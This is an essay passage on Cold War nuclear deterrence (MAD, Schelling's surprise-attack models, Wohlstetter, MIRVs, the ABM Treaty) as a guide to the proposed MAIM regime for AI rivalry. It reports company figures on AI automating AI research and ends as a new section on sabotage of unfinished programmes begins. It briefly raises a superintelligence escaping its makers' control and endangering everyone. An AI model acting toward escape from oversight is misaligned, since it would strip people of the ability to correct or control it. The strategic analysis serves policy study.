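# Mutual Assured Destruction and the Deterrence of Superintelligence: Whether the Logic of Stability Carries Over

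## Deterrence, first strikes and the question about AI

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack, so that attacking first is suicidal. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition during the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a similar arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for states competing to build advanced AI. Under MAIM, a state that sought AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Whether MAIM would calm rivals as MAD did depends on how threats work, and strategists have a fairly exact vocabulary for that, most of it from the two decades after 1945.

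### What makes a threat deter

To deter someone is to keep them from an act by making the act look like a bad bargain or a likely failure. The threat does the work, as Quillette's *Deterrence after Ukraine* (2022) stresses, and not the use of force: a state that has to carry out its threat has already failed to deter. In the simplest model, which the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* sets out, a threat deters when

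*chance that the defender acts on the threat × cost to the attacker > chance that the attack succeeds × benefit to the attacker*

Suppose a government values a neighbour's province at 100 and thinks it has an even chance of seizing it. Its expected gain from attacking is 50. If it would lose 1,000 from retaliation and sees a 10% chance that the neighbour will retaliate, its expected loss is 100, so the threat deters it. If it puts the chance at 4%, its expected loss is 40, and the same threat fails to deter it. All of these figures are the government's own estimates, and they may be wrong.

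A threat is credible when its target believes that the side making it can carry it out and would do so. With nuclear weapons, it is harder to believe that a state would carry out the threat, because doing so may destroy that state too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that the strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since both would burn. But either can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely, and the other has reason to fear that. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It can work without anyone choosing catastrophe, as long as both sides can see the risk.

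The other side must also know which act would trigger the response. A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. Geopolx's *Deterrence Theory* gives the Korean War as a possible example of a badly drawn line. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appeared to leave South Korea outside the US defence perimeter, and North Korea, which invaded in 1950, may have misjudged what the United States would do.

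There are two ways to tip the inequality toward deterrence. Deterrence by punishment raises the left side by threatening harm greater than the act's benefit, as when a state warns that it will answer the bombing of its capital by bombing the attacker's. Deterrence by denial lowers the right side by making the act unlikely to succeed, as when a state lines its coast with missiles that would sink an invasion fleet. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, models a defender who must divide a military budget between the two, where denial disrupts the aggressor's forces ("guns") and punishment damages its civilian goods ("butter"). In the AI debate, hardening means protecting a project against espionage, cyberattack or physical attack, which is denial aimed at a saboteur.

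The formula compares attacking with a peace that continues as before, so it leaves out any harm that could come from not attacking. A government that expects to be attacked tomorrow, or permanently overtaken next year, will weigh that harm too, and may attack despite a threat that would deter it if it felt secure.

### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack made before the other side has attacked, such as a surprise salvo against a rival's missile silos. Its aim is usually to disarm the other side or stop it from gaining a capability. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. A country has it if, for example, its missile submarines can still fire after its silos and airfields are destroyed. Two sides that both have this capability are like two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other but only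 at the risk of its own life. J. Robert Oppenheimer made this comparison about America and the Soviet Union in 1953, as Kluth recounts.

First-strike stability is a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first, even if it fears that the other may attack. This fear matters because two governments that do not want war can still end up in one if each thinks that the other is about to attack and that whoever strikes first will fare better. If striking first brings no advantage, they may still fear an attack, but neither has a reason to act on that fear.

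Fear can prompt a first strike in two ways, which differ mainly in timing. Preemption is attacking because the other side's attack seems imminent, as when an air force sees enemy bombers fuelling and destroys them on the ground. It requires evidence of what the enemy is doing now. Prevention is attacking now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, so it relies on a forecast of what the rival will be able to do, and will want to do, years ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the American deliberations of the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, and the proposal by Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, though most of the attacks they discuss would be preventive, because the targets are projects that have not yet produced a weapon.

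### Superintelligence and the road to it

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Popular accounts sometimes include a lack of human control in the definition, as when Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an AI so clever that its creators can neither understand nor control it. For strategy it helps to treat ability and control separately, because a rival could have grounds for alarm whether or not the makers stayed in control. They might use an obedient superintelligence against other states, and if it escaped their control it might endanger everybody.

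Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. It refines the older idea of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as the point at which systems can build their own successors entirely. Hendrycks and his co-authors picture many AI systems rather than one program rewriting itself. In their illustration, developers make an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then copy it 10,000 times. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

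A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could mount significant resistance. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the near-synonym "strategic monopoly" and contrasts it with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most contests but their nuclear deterrent still holds. A recursion might level off before it produced a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might not give its owner a decisive advantage, because turning designs into working weapons requires experiments and supply chains that take time.

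### How much AI research AI does

Governments have reason to take these ideas seriously because the companies that would build such systems now publish figures on how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Also in September, more than twenty researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They judge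 that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. That might set off an "intelligence explosion", which they define as the compression of years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think a state could use such an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the prospect could push rivals towards taking or threatening preemptive action.

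Political leaders have not all drawn the intended conclusion. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki himself called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Yet Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A government can doubt the danger and still want the lead, and its rivals will take that ambition into account when they plan.

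The companies' figures should be read with some care. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth of five levels on Anthropic's scale, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At the fifth level, the AI works with no human in the loop, and Anthropic found that none of the research areas it measured were at that level. Anthropic also used Claude, its own product, to produce the 26% estimate. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels.

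Automation is uneven across research tasks, according to OpenAI's figures. A November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that serves finished models.

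More agent labour has not so far brought a matching jump in results. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), cites the November report's figures showing that agents' working time grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate, which runs from late 2024, is 14 points a year. The trend looks about a sixth steeper, though the different starting dates and measurers could account for some of that. Staff still credited humans with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

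Cunningham and eight co-authors asked directly whether the process had begun to feed itself. By a self-sustaining acceleration Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mean that AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find; and better algorithms yield more capable AI, which in turn finds more improvements. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the links within a loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

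*strength of the algorithm loop + strength of the AI-capability loop > 1*

In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the first loop alone falls well below 1 because ideas get harder to find and steady growth takes ever more researchers. AI would have to make up the difference. When Cunningham and his co-authors fitted the model to the available data, they found that to do that, each one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the productivity gains that AI engineers report gave about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. So in mid-September 2026 they found no self-sustaining acceleration. But they found that the return was rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They warn that both the data and the model are highly uncertain.

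Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold lay ahead, and their more dramatic numbers concern a later stage, after AI has taken over all AI research. Progress at that stage depends on the return to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, the growing AI workforce outruns diminishing returns and progress speeds up, but below 1 the acceleration fades. They take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. It could be slower, because experiments may need more computing power as models grow, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more.

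Outsiders may not be able to tell in time whether an extreme scenario is developing. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January 2026 that such scenarios might be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that evidence on automated research came almost entirely from patchy information that companies released voluntarily. A foreign intelligence service trying to judge a rival's project would start with less evidence than that.

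### What "first-strike capability" can mean

In nuclear strategy, the phrase means the ability to destroy so much of a rival's nuclear force in one attack that the rival cannot answer with devastating force. The target is an arsenal that already exists. If the attack only partly succeeds, the attacker may lose its cities in retaliation.

Applied to AI, the phrase can mean the ability to sabotage a rival's project before completion, for example by corrupting a training run or firing missiles at a data centre. The target does not yet exist as a weapon. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, was an attack of this type. A nuclear-armed victim of such sabotage keeps all its missiles and can rebuild what it lost, so a state might be very good at sabotage and still have no hope of disarming a rival.

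Superintelligence might also give a state the power to disarm its rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine AI that reveals the position of submarines, pinpoints mobile missile launchers, or enables a missile defence that stops whatever survives an attack. Nobody has this capability, and it may never come. But the expectation of it connects the other meanings, because a state that believed a rival was a year or two from being able to disarm it would have a motive to sabotage the rival's project today.

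MAD depends on a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on a threat to strike before any attack has occurred. Does the mechanism that made nuclear rivals cautious exist between AI rivals? If not, does the threat of a first strike restrain them, or does it give them a reason to speed up and conceal their work?

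## 1945 to 1991: how secure retaliation removed the reason to strike first

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Until then, the Soviet Union could not answer a nuclear attack in kind, and some prominent people in the West wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared.

### The American monopoly and preventive war

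John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the atomic bomb and later advised the US Air Force, was among the bluntest advocates of striking first. According to his obituary in Life magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States after the war to build more powerful atomic weapons immediately and use them before the Soviets had any. He thought world government was inevitable because the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs separately, but that nobody could establish it while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. Blair also quotes him as saying in 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Later writers took the remark from Blair, who does not say who heard it. If the date is right, von Neumann was still pressing for war after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

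Hendrycks and his co-authors count Bertrand Russell as an advocate of preventive strikes too, but scholars disagree about what he proposed. In October 1945 Russell called for an American-led confederation with a monopoly of force, and for pressure on the Soviet Union to join it. If the Soviet Union still refused after time for reflection, he thought war would be justified, and he wrote that a casus belli "would not be difficult to find". Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, reads this as a conditional threat intended to prevent war. Soviet leaders could have avoided attack by accepting international control of atomic energy, whereas von Neumann's remark set no condition they could meet. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war.

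Much of the dispute over whether Russell advocated preventive war concerns a talk he gave at Westminster School in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered Russell arguing that America had to attack before the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, pointed out that Russell had spoken only of what would follow if Soviet aggression continued. Lawson answered that Russell expected it to continue. Russell added to the confusion in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated a preventive war and he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Blitz attributes such statements to faulty memory. A threat that its author expects to carry out is hard to tell from a plan, but the condition still matters because it gives the other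 side a way to avoid war.

Blitz does find a gap in Russell's case. Russell never answered George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed patient containment of the Soviet Union. Kennan had warned that threats could push a government into a position where it could not back down, even if it saw that backing down was sensible.

The idea of preventive war was widespread in Washington, though Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first offended an American ideal. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said openly that the country should consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace. An Air Force general, Orvil Anderson, boasted that he could break up the five Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to, and his superiors suspended him. Time's *Background For War* (1950), which reported both statements, judged that such a war would be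 a military blunder because Soviet leaders could abandon their ruined cities and rule from the capitals of Western Europe. The Americans would then have to bomb their own allies, invade the continent or leave it in Soviet hands. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded in 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

American officials formally rejected preventive war in April 1950, in the strategy document NSC-68. They expected many Americans, and even more Europeans, to doubt that such a war was just, and they thought victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict. Fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation played little part in American restraint in these years. The United States held back mainly because it had too few bombs to be sure of winning and because its leaders disliked the idea of preventive war.

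### Bombers on open airfields

By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs and aircraft to carry them, and many people concluded that all-out war had become impossible. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's main think tank, set out to show that they were wrong. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), published in Foreign Affairs in January 1959, lists Winston Churchill, Kennan and Dean Acheson among those who believed in this automatic stalemate. He argued that they were counting the weapons each side owned before a war, but that deterrence depends on how many the victim could still use after being attacked.

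Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even with ten thousand missiles the Soviets would be mad to attack an America that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the Americans kept the bombers at separate sites, in shelters that a warhead could destroy only if they lay within its crater, the chance that any one of them would survive the missiles aimed at it was about one in a million.

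The real American force was far larger but stood on a small number of bases. The columnist Joseph Alsop had written that an attacker would need to hit 400 bases within NATO at almost the same moment. Wohlstetter replied that this figure was more than ten times too high. Air Force records showed that bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, though many people believed that a third of them were in the air at any time. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter still put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. So the United States could not protect its bombers simply by adding more of them and more bases.

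Surviving the attack was also only one of six hurdles that he set for a retaliatory force:

- operating safely and affordably in peacetime
- surviving the enemy's attack
- making the decision to retaliate and communicating it
- reaching enemy territory with enough fuel
- getting past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles
- destroying the target despite shelters and evacuation

The losses multiply from one hurdle to the next. If each of 1,000 bombers has an 80% chance of passing each of the last five hurdles, about 330 complete their mission. If the chance of surviving the enemy's attack falls to 10% and the other four chances stay at 80%, about 40 do. An attacker could therefore gain a great deal by catching the bombers on the ground, and their owner could save many of them by launching first.

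Wohlstetter argued that the likelihood of a Soviet attack depended on what else Soviet leaders feared, though he did not claim that an attack was likely. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its planners expected to lose fewer people than that after attacking, and if the alternative was revolt in Eastern Europe or an American first strike, attacking might look like the smaller risk.

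His forecasts were too pessimistic about the American force. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, so for some years the Soviet force was the more vulnerable of the two. This was still dangerous, because a government whose weapons would not survive an attack has more reason to use them early in a crisis, and its enemy has to take that into account.

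### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, tried to model mathematically how two sides that prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He published his analysis as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and then made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960; Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence, and that fear is a reason to shoot first.

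A simplified version of Schelling's reasoning shows how much fear it takes. Suppose that a government which strikes first loses *a*, through whatever retaliation follows. If it waits and its rival strikes, it loses *b*. If both wait, it loses nothing. When it puts the probability of a strike by its rival at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, so striking first is the cheaper choice when

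*p > a / b*

Suppose first that both sides' forces are vulnerable. A government loses 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, but only 20 if it strikes first, because it destroys most of the enemy's weapons. The threshold is 20/100, so it has a reason to attack once it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will. Now suppose that both sides can retaliate securely. A government that strikes first still suffers a devastating reply and loses 95, so it gains by moving first only if it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming.

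Schelling stated the rule in terms of two mistakes: attacking a rival who would have stayed at peace, and holding back from a rival who then attacks. A player should hold back as long as the odds that the rival will attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), are lower than the loss from a mistaken attack divided by the loss from mistaken restraint. In the example with vulnerable forces, those losses are 20 and 80, so the tipping point is odds of one to four, which is the same 20% probability.

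The rule simplifies the decision. It assumes that a government would lose as much by striking first whether or not its rival was about to attack, that each government chooses only once, and that it can assign numbers to disasters nobody has experienced. It also treats *p* as fixed, although a rival's willingness to attack depends on what the rival fears. When both forces become secure, *p* should also fall, because the rival faces the high threshold too.

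The most important assumption is that peace involves no loss. If a government expects peace to leave it worse off by an amount *c*, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). With vulnerable forces and *c* = 10, it drops from 20% to about 11%. Once *c* exceeds 20, the government gains by attacking even if it is certain its rival will never attack first. This was von Neumann's position in the 1940s, when *a* was fairly low because the Soviets had no bomb, and he expected delay to be very harmful. With secure retaliation and *a* = 95, a government would have the same motive to attack only if peace looked almost as bad as nuclear war.

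Schelling had expected a small chance of attack to grow as each side worried about the other's worries, but he found no such spiral between players who calculate coolly and know the facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80% for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point is 50%. War is certain above it, but below it fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the chance of attack.

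One unreliable side is enough to make both attack. If one side has an 80% chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 20% chance, the more reliable side attacks in self-defence. The less reliable side would have preferred to wait, but it can foresee that attack, so it attacks too.

A gradual spiral does appear when governments depend on warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. For a given amount of spending, a system that misses fewer real attacks will raise more false alarms. A government that becomes more afraid will therefore retaliate on weaker evidence, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Its rival then has more reason to be afraid and may lower its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither can check what rule the other will follow in an emergency.

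They can, however, reduce what is at stake in the decision. Schelling showed that a government may benefit from giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise, because a rival with less to fear has less reason to attack. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

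### Submarines, silos and assured destruction

That reasoning led Schelling to distinguish the balance of forces from the stability of that balance. In a Western gunfight, either man can kill the other, so the two are evenly matched, but the one who draws first lives. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing early. Measures against surprise attack should therefore prioritize protecting weapons over protecting people. He thought 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving.

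Submarines came closest to what Schelling wanted. The US Navy sent the first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960, carrying sixteen of them. Its crew did not need to fire early to avoid destruction, because the enemy did not know where it was. Schelling argued that Americans should not wish to be the only ones with such submarines, because if the Soviets had to worry about an American surprise attack, the Americans had to worry about what the Soviets might do to avert it. He accepted that the Navy had to keep searching for ways to detect submarines, but hoped that the problem was insoluble. Advances in AI have since put some doubt on whether it is. Wohlstetter had earlier warned that a submarine might survive but never receive the order to fire, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the command centres. The Navy later used aircraft to relay orders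 to its submarines.

Concrete silos protected missiles on land. From 1962 the United States installed Minuteman missiles underground, and it had 1,000 by 1967. They burned solid fuel, so crews could keep them ready for long periods. The earlier Thor and Jupiter missiles had to be filled with liquid oxygen shortly before launch. A missile that missed by two or three miles could still wreck a large city, but it would probably leave a silo intact, because a silo could withstand anything but a near hit.

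With accuracy that poor, larger forces were safer. Schelling assumed that one missile had a 50% chance of destroying another, and that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it began with 200, its enemy would have to fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. Against 400 missiles the enemy would need about 800, and against 800 about 2,400. Adding missiles to both sides made a disarming attack harder and cheating on an agreement less rewarding. Schelling called the model too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. But it shows why disarmament does not automatically bring stability, since two countries with ten missiles each could have more to fear from a surprise attack than two with a thousand each.

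Weapons that can kill only civilians give their owner no reason to attack first, because they cannot prevent retaliation. The incentive to strike first comes from weapons accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos, even if they kill far fewer people. Schelling compared the vulnerability of each side's entire population to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that these hostages stayed at home.

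Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, turned this into a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. "Assured destruction" meant a second-strike capability large enough to inflict "unacceptable damage". His department's definition of unacceptable damage changed over the years, and by 1968 it was the death of a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and the loss of half of Soviet industry. Two of his former analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the underlying estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Delivering 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Delivering 800 would raise these figures to 39% and 77%. Warheads beyond the first few hundred added little damage, and McNamara used this argument to refuse Air Force requests for more missiles.

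The standard determined the size of the force but not its targets, and American war plans continued to assign many weapons to Soviet bases and missiles. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) dates assured destruction as American strategy to the years from 1964 to 1973, after which came strategies of controlling escalation and of "countervailing" Soviet power. The Soviet Union hardened its own silos and sent missile submarines to sea, and by about 1970 each country could devastate the other after absorbing an attack. This remained true after American strategy changed.

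Some Soviet officers had accepted the point before then. Time's *Russia Don't Shoot* reported an article by Major General Nikolai Talensky of the Soviet General Staff, who expected a nuclear war to kill 500 to 600 million people. He granted that surprise had advantages but thought the victim could still strike back. The article was public and may have been partly propaganda, so it is weak evidence of what Soviet planners thought in private.

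### Why multiple warheads reopened the problem

Schelling's arithmetic assumed that each missile carried one warhead. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads able to strike different targets, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. Guidance also improved, so a single warhead had a good chance of destroying a silo.

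Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, and each warhead independently has an 80% chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 40 silos are left. The attack uses 2,000 warheads, which fit on 200 missiles with ten warheads each, so each missile the attacker launches destroys, on average, almost five of the defender's.

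With single-warhead missiles, the same attack would use 2,000 missiles to destroy 960. A country with 1,000 could not attempt it. If it fired one at each silo, it would have no missiles left and its enemy would have 200.

Multiple warheads also removed the safety that Schelling had found in large numbers of missiles. The table uses his 50% chance of a kill and shows how many missiles an attacker must fire to reduce the defender's force to 100.

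| Defender's missiles | Attacker's missiles, one warhead each | Attacker's missiles, ten warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 400 | 800 | 80 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 240 |

In the last column, the attacker always needs fewer missiles than it destroys. Missiles with many warheads are also tempting targets. If the 1,000 silos in the earlier example held ten-warhead missiles, an attacker could destroy 9,600 warheads by using 2,000. Each side could see that its best weapons were the ones its opponent had most reason to destroy, and that it would gain most from them by striking first.

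Real attacks would probably have gone less well than the calculation suggests. The first explosion over a silo might destroy the second incoming warhead. A guidance error might push every warhead off target in the same direction, so their failures would not be independent. If the true chance of a kill were 60% instead of 80%, 160 silos would survive instead of 40. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads landed, though that would mean trusting the warning system in the way Schelling feared. The calculation also leaves out American submarines at sea, which carried thousands of warheads that no Soviet attack on land could reach. So MIRVs made land-based missiles vulnerable and both governments more nervous, but they did not give either side a way to disarm the other.

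### Why a weak defence could be dangerous

Missile defence raised a similar problem because a shield could be combined with a first strike. McNamara made this case against defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, gave what was in effect the common-sense reply, that a shield is harmless to anyone who does not attack.

A defence that can stop 100 warheads makes almost no difference if an enemy fires 1,000 single-warhead missiles, because 900 get through. But if the country with the defence attacks first and leaves its enemy only 40 missiles, as in the silo example, it can stop all of them. In Schelling's terms, the defence barely reduces *b*, the loss from suffering a full attack, but sharply reduces *a*, the loss from striking first. This lowers the defended country's threshold for striking first. Its enemy knows this, and may attack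 while its force is still whole or build more missiles to restore its ability to retaliate. If the 40 surviving missiles carried three warheads each, 20 of the 120 warheads would get past the defence, but an attacker might still prefer that to 900.

Defending cities weakens the enemy's deterrent, while defending missile silos strengthens one's own without threatening the enemy's. Schelling pointed out that a 50-50 chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb was not much comfort, but that a defence which preserved a good part of the bomber force could guarantee terrible retaliation.

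The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, largely followed this logic. It banned both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States built a site beside its silos in North Dakota and closed it in 1976.

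The treaty had critics from the start, on moral as well as strategic grounds. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, used the acronym MAD to mock the idea that a government should deliberately leave its own people exposed. Ronald Reagan made a similar objection in March 1983 when he proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Perfect shields on both sides might have been better than mutual vulnerability, but the two countries would first have had to spend years with imperfect shields, when a first strike would look most attractive.

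### Did MAD keep the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and neither used a nuclear weapon after 1945. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the classic explanation in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once each side could retaliate, he argued, neither could win an all-out war in any useful sense. Leaders would therefore avoid serious crises and mostly leave the existing order alone. Having more weapons would bring little political benefit, because the weaker side could still destroy the stronger.

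Peace between the two countries fits this account, but it could also have lasted because both had lived through the Second World War and neither wanted territory that the other considered vital. The most dangerous crisis, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, came before the Soviet Union had a dependable second-strike capability. American strategic forces were many times larger, yet President Kennedy chose a blockade over an attack, partly because even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed American cities. This suggests that retaliation can deter even when it is far from assured. It also means that the peace of the early 1960s is not evidence that the full conditions of MAD prevent war, since those conditions did not yet exist.

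More recent historians of nuclear strategy have questioned whether the superpowers ever accepted mutual vulnerability. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that secure retaliation was difficult to achieve and that governments never trusted it to last. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), describes how the United States kept seeking an advantage after 1972 by making its missiles more accurate, tracking Soviet submarines and preparing to attack Soviet command systems. Njolstad had earlier summed up American policy across the Cold War as "a continuous search for superiority". Gavin, in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), adds that the leading theories and histories have failed to explain important nuclear choices by American leaders.

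Jervis knew that governments behaved this way, but thought they were applying old ideas about military superiority to weapons that had made those ideas useless. Lieber, Press and Green reply that the competition was reasonable, because better technology could have made one side's forces vulnerable again. They disagree largely about how close either country came to a usable first strike. What governments bought supports the critics, since few would spend so much on finding submarines if they thought it hopeless. But once both sides had large forces at sea, no leader in Washington or Moscow is known to have come near the confidence needed to launch a first strike.

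A false alarm in 1983 shows how much could depend on trust in retaliation. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Soviet warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and the United States was due to begin placing new missiles in West Germany before the end of the year that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, and he reported a malfunction. The alarm had been caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellite system misidentified as rocket flames.

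Petrov's superiors and the political leadership would still have had to decide on any launch, and some of them might have shared his doubts, so popular accounts go too far when they say he personally prevented a nuclear war. Schelling's model explains why the incident was still dangerous. The Soviet Union kept most of its strategic warheads in silos on land, and its leaders feared that an American attack could destroy both the missiles and the people with authority to launch them. The less they trusted their ability to retaliate later, the more weight they had to give to a warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling had argued that forces able to survive an attack were the best protection against accidental war, because their owner could wait to find out whether a warning was real. Any government sure that its submarines could retaliate could safely have ignored the warning of five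 missiles that Petrov received.

Secure retaliation also did nothing to end the arms race and in some ways fed it. A force that was safe in one decade might not be safe in the next, so each side kept expanding its forces to guard against weapons the other had not yet built. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* records that Air Force magazine introduced Wohlstetter's article with the lesson that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had argued against confusing deterrence with a larger force, but his warnings about vulnerability were easy to use as an argument for one. The agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile, which they did. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.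 The first treaty to require large cuts in long-range weapons, START, came only in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

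## 1962 to 2026: attacks on unfinished weapons programmes

Governments have spent decades deciding whether to attack each other's unfinished nuclear programmes, and their experience is a better guide to MAIM than MAD is. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares the sabotage of AI projects to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, though strictly speaking that was prevention.

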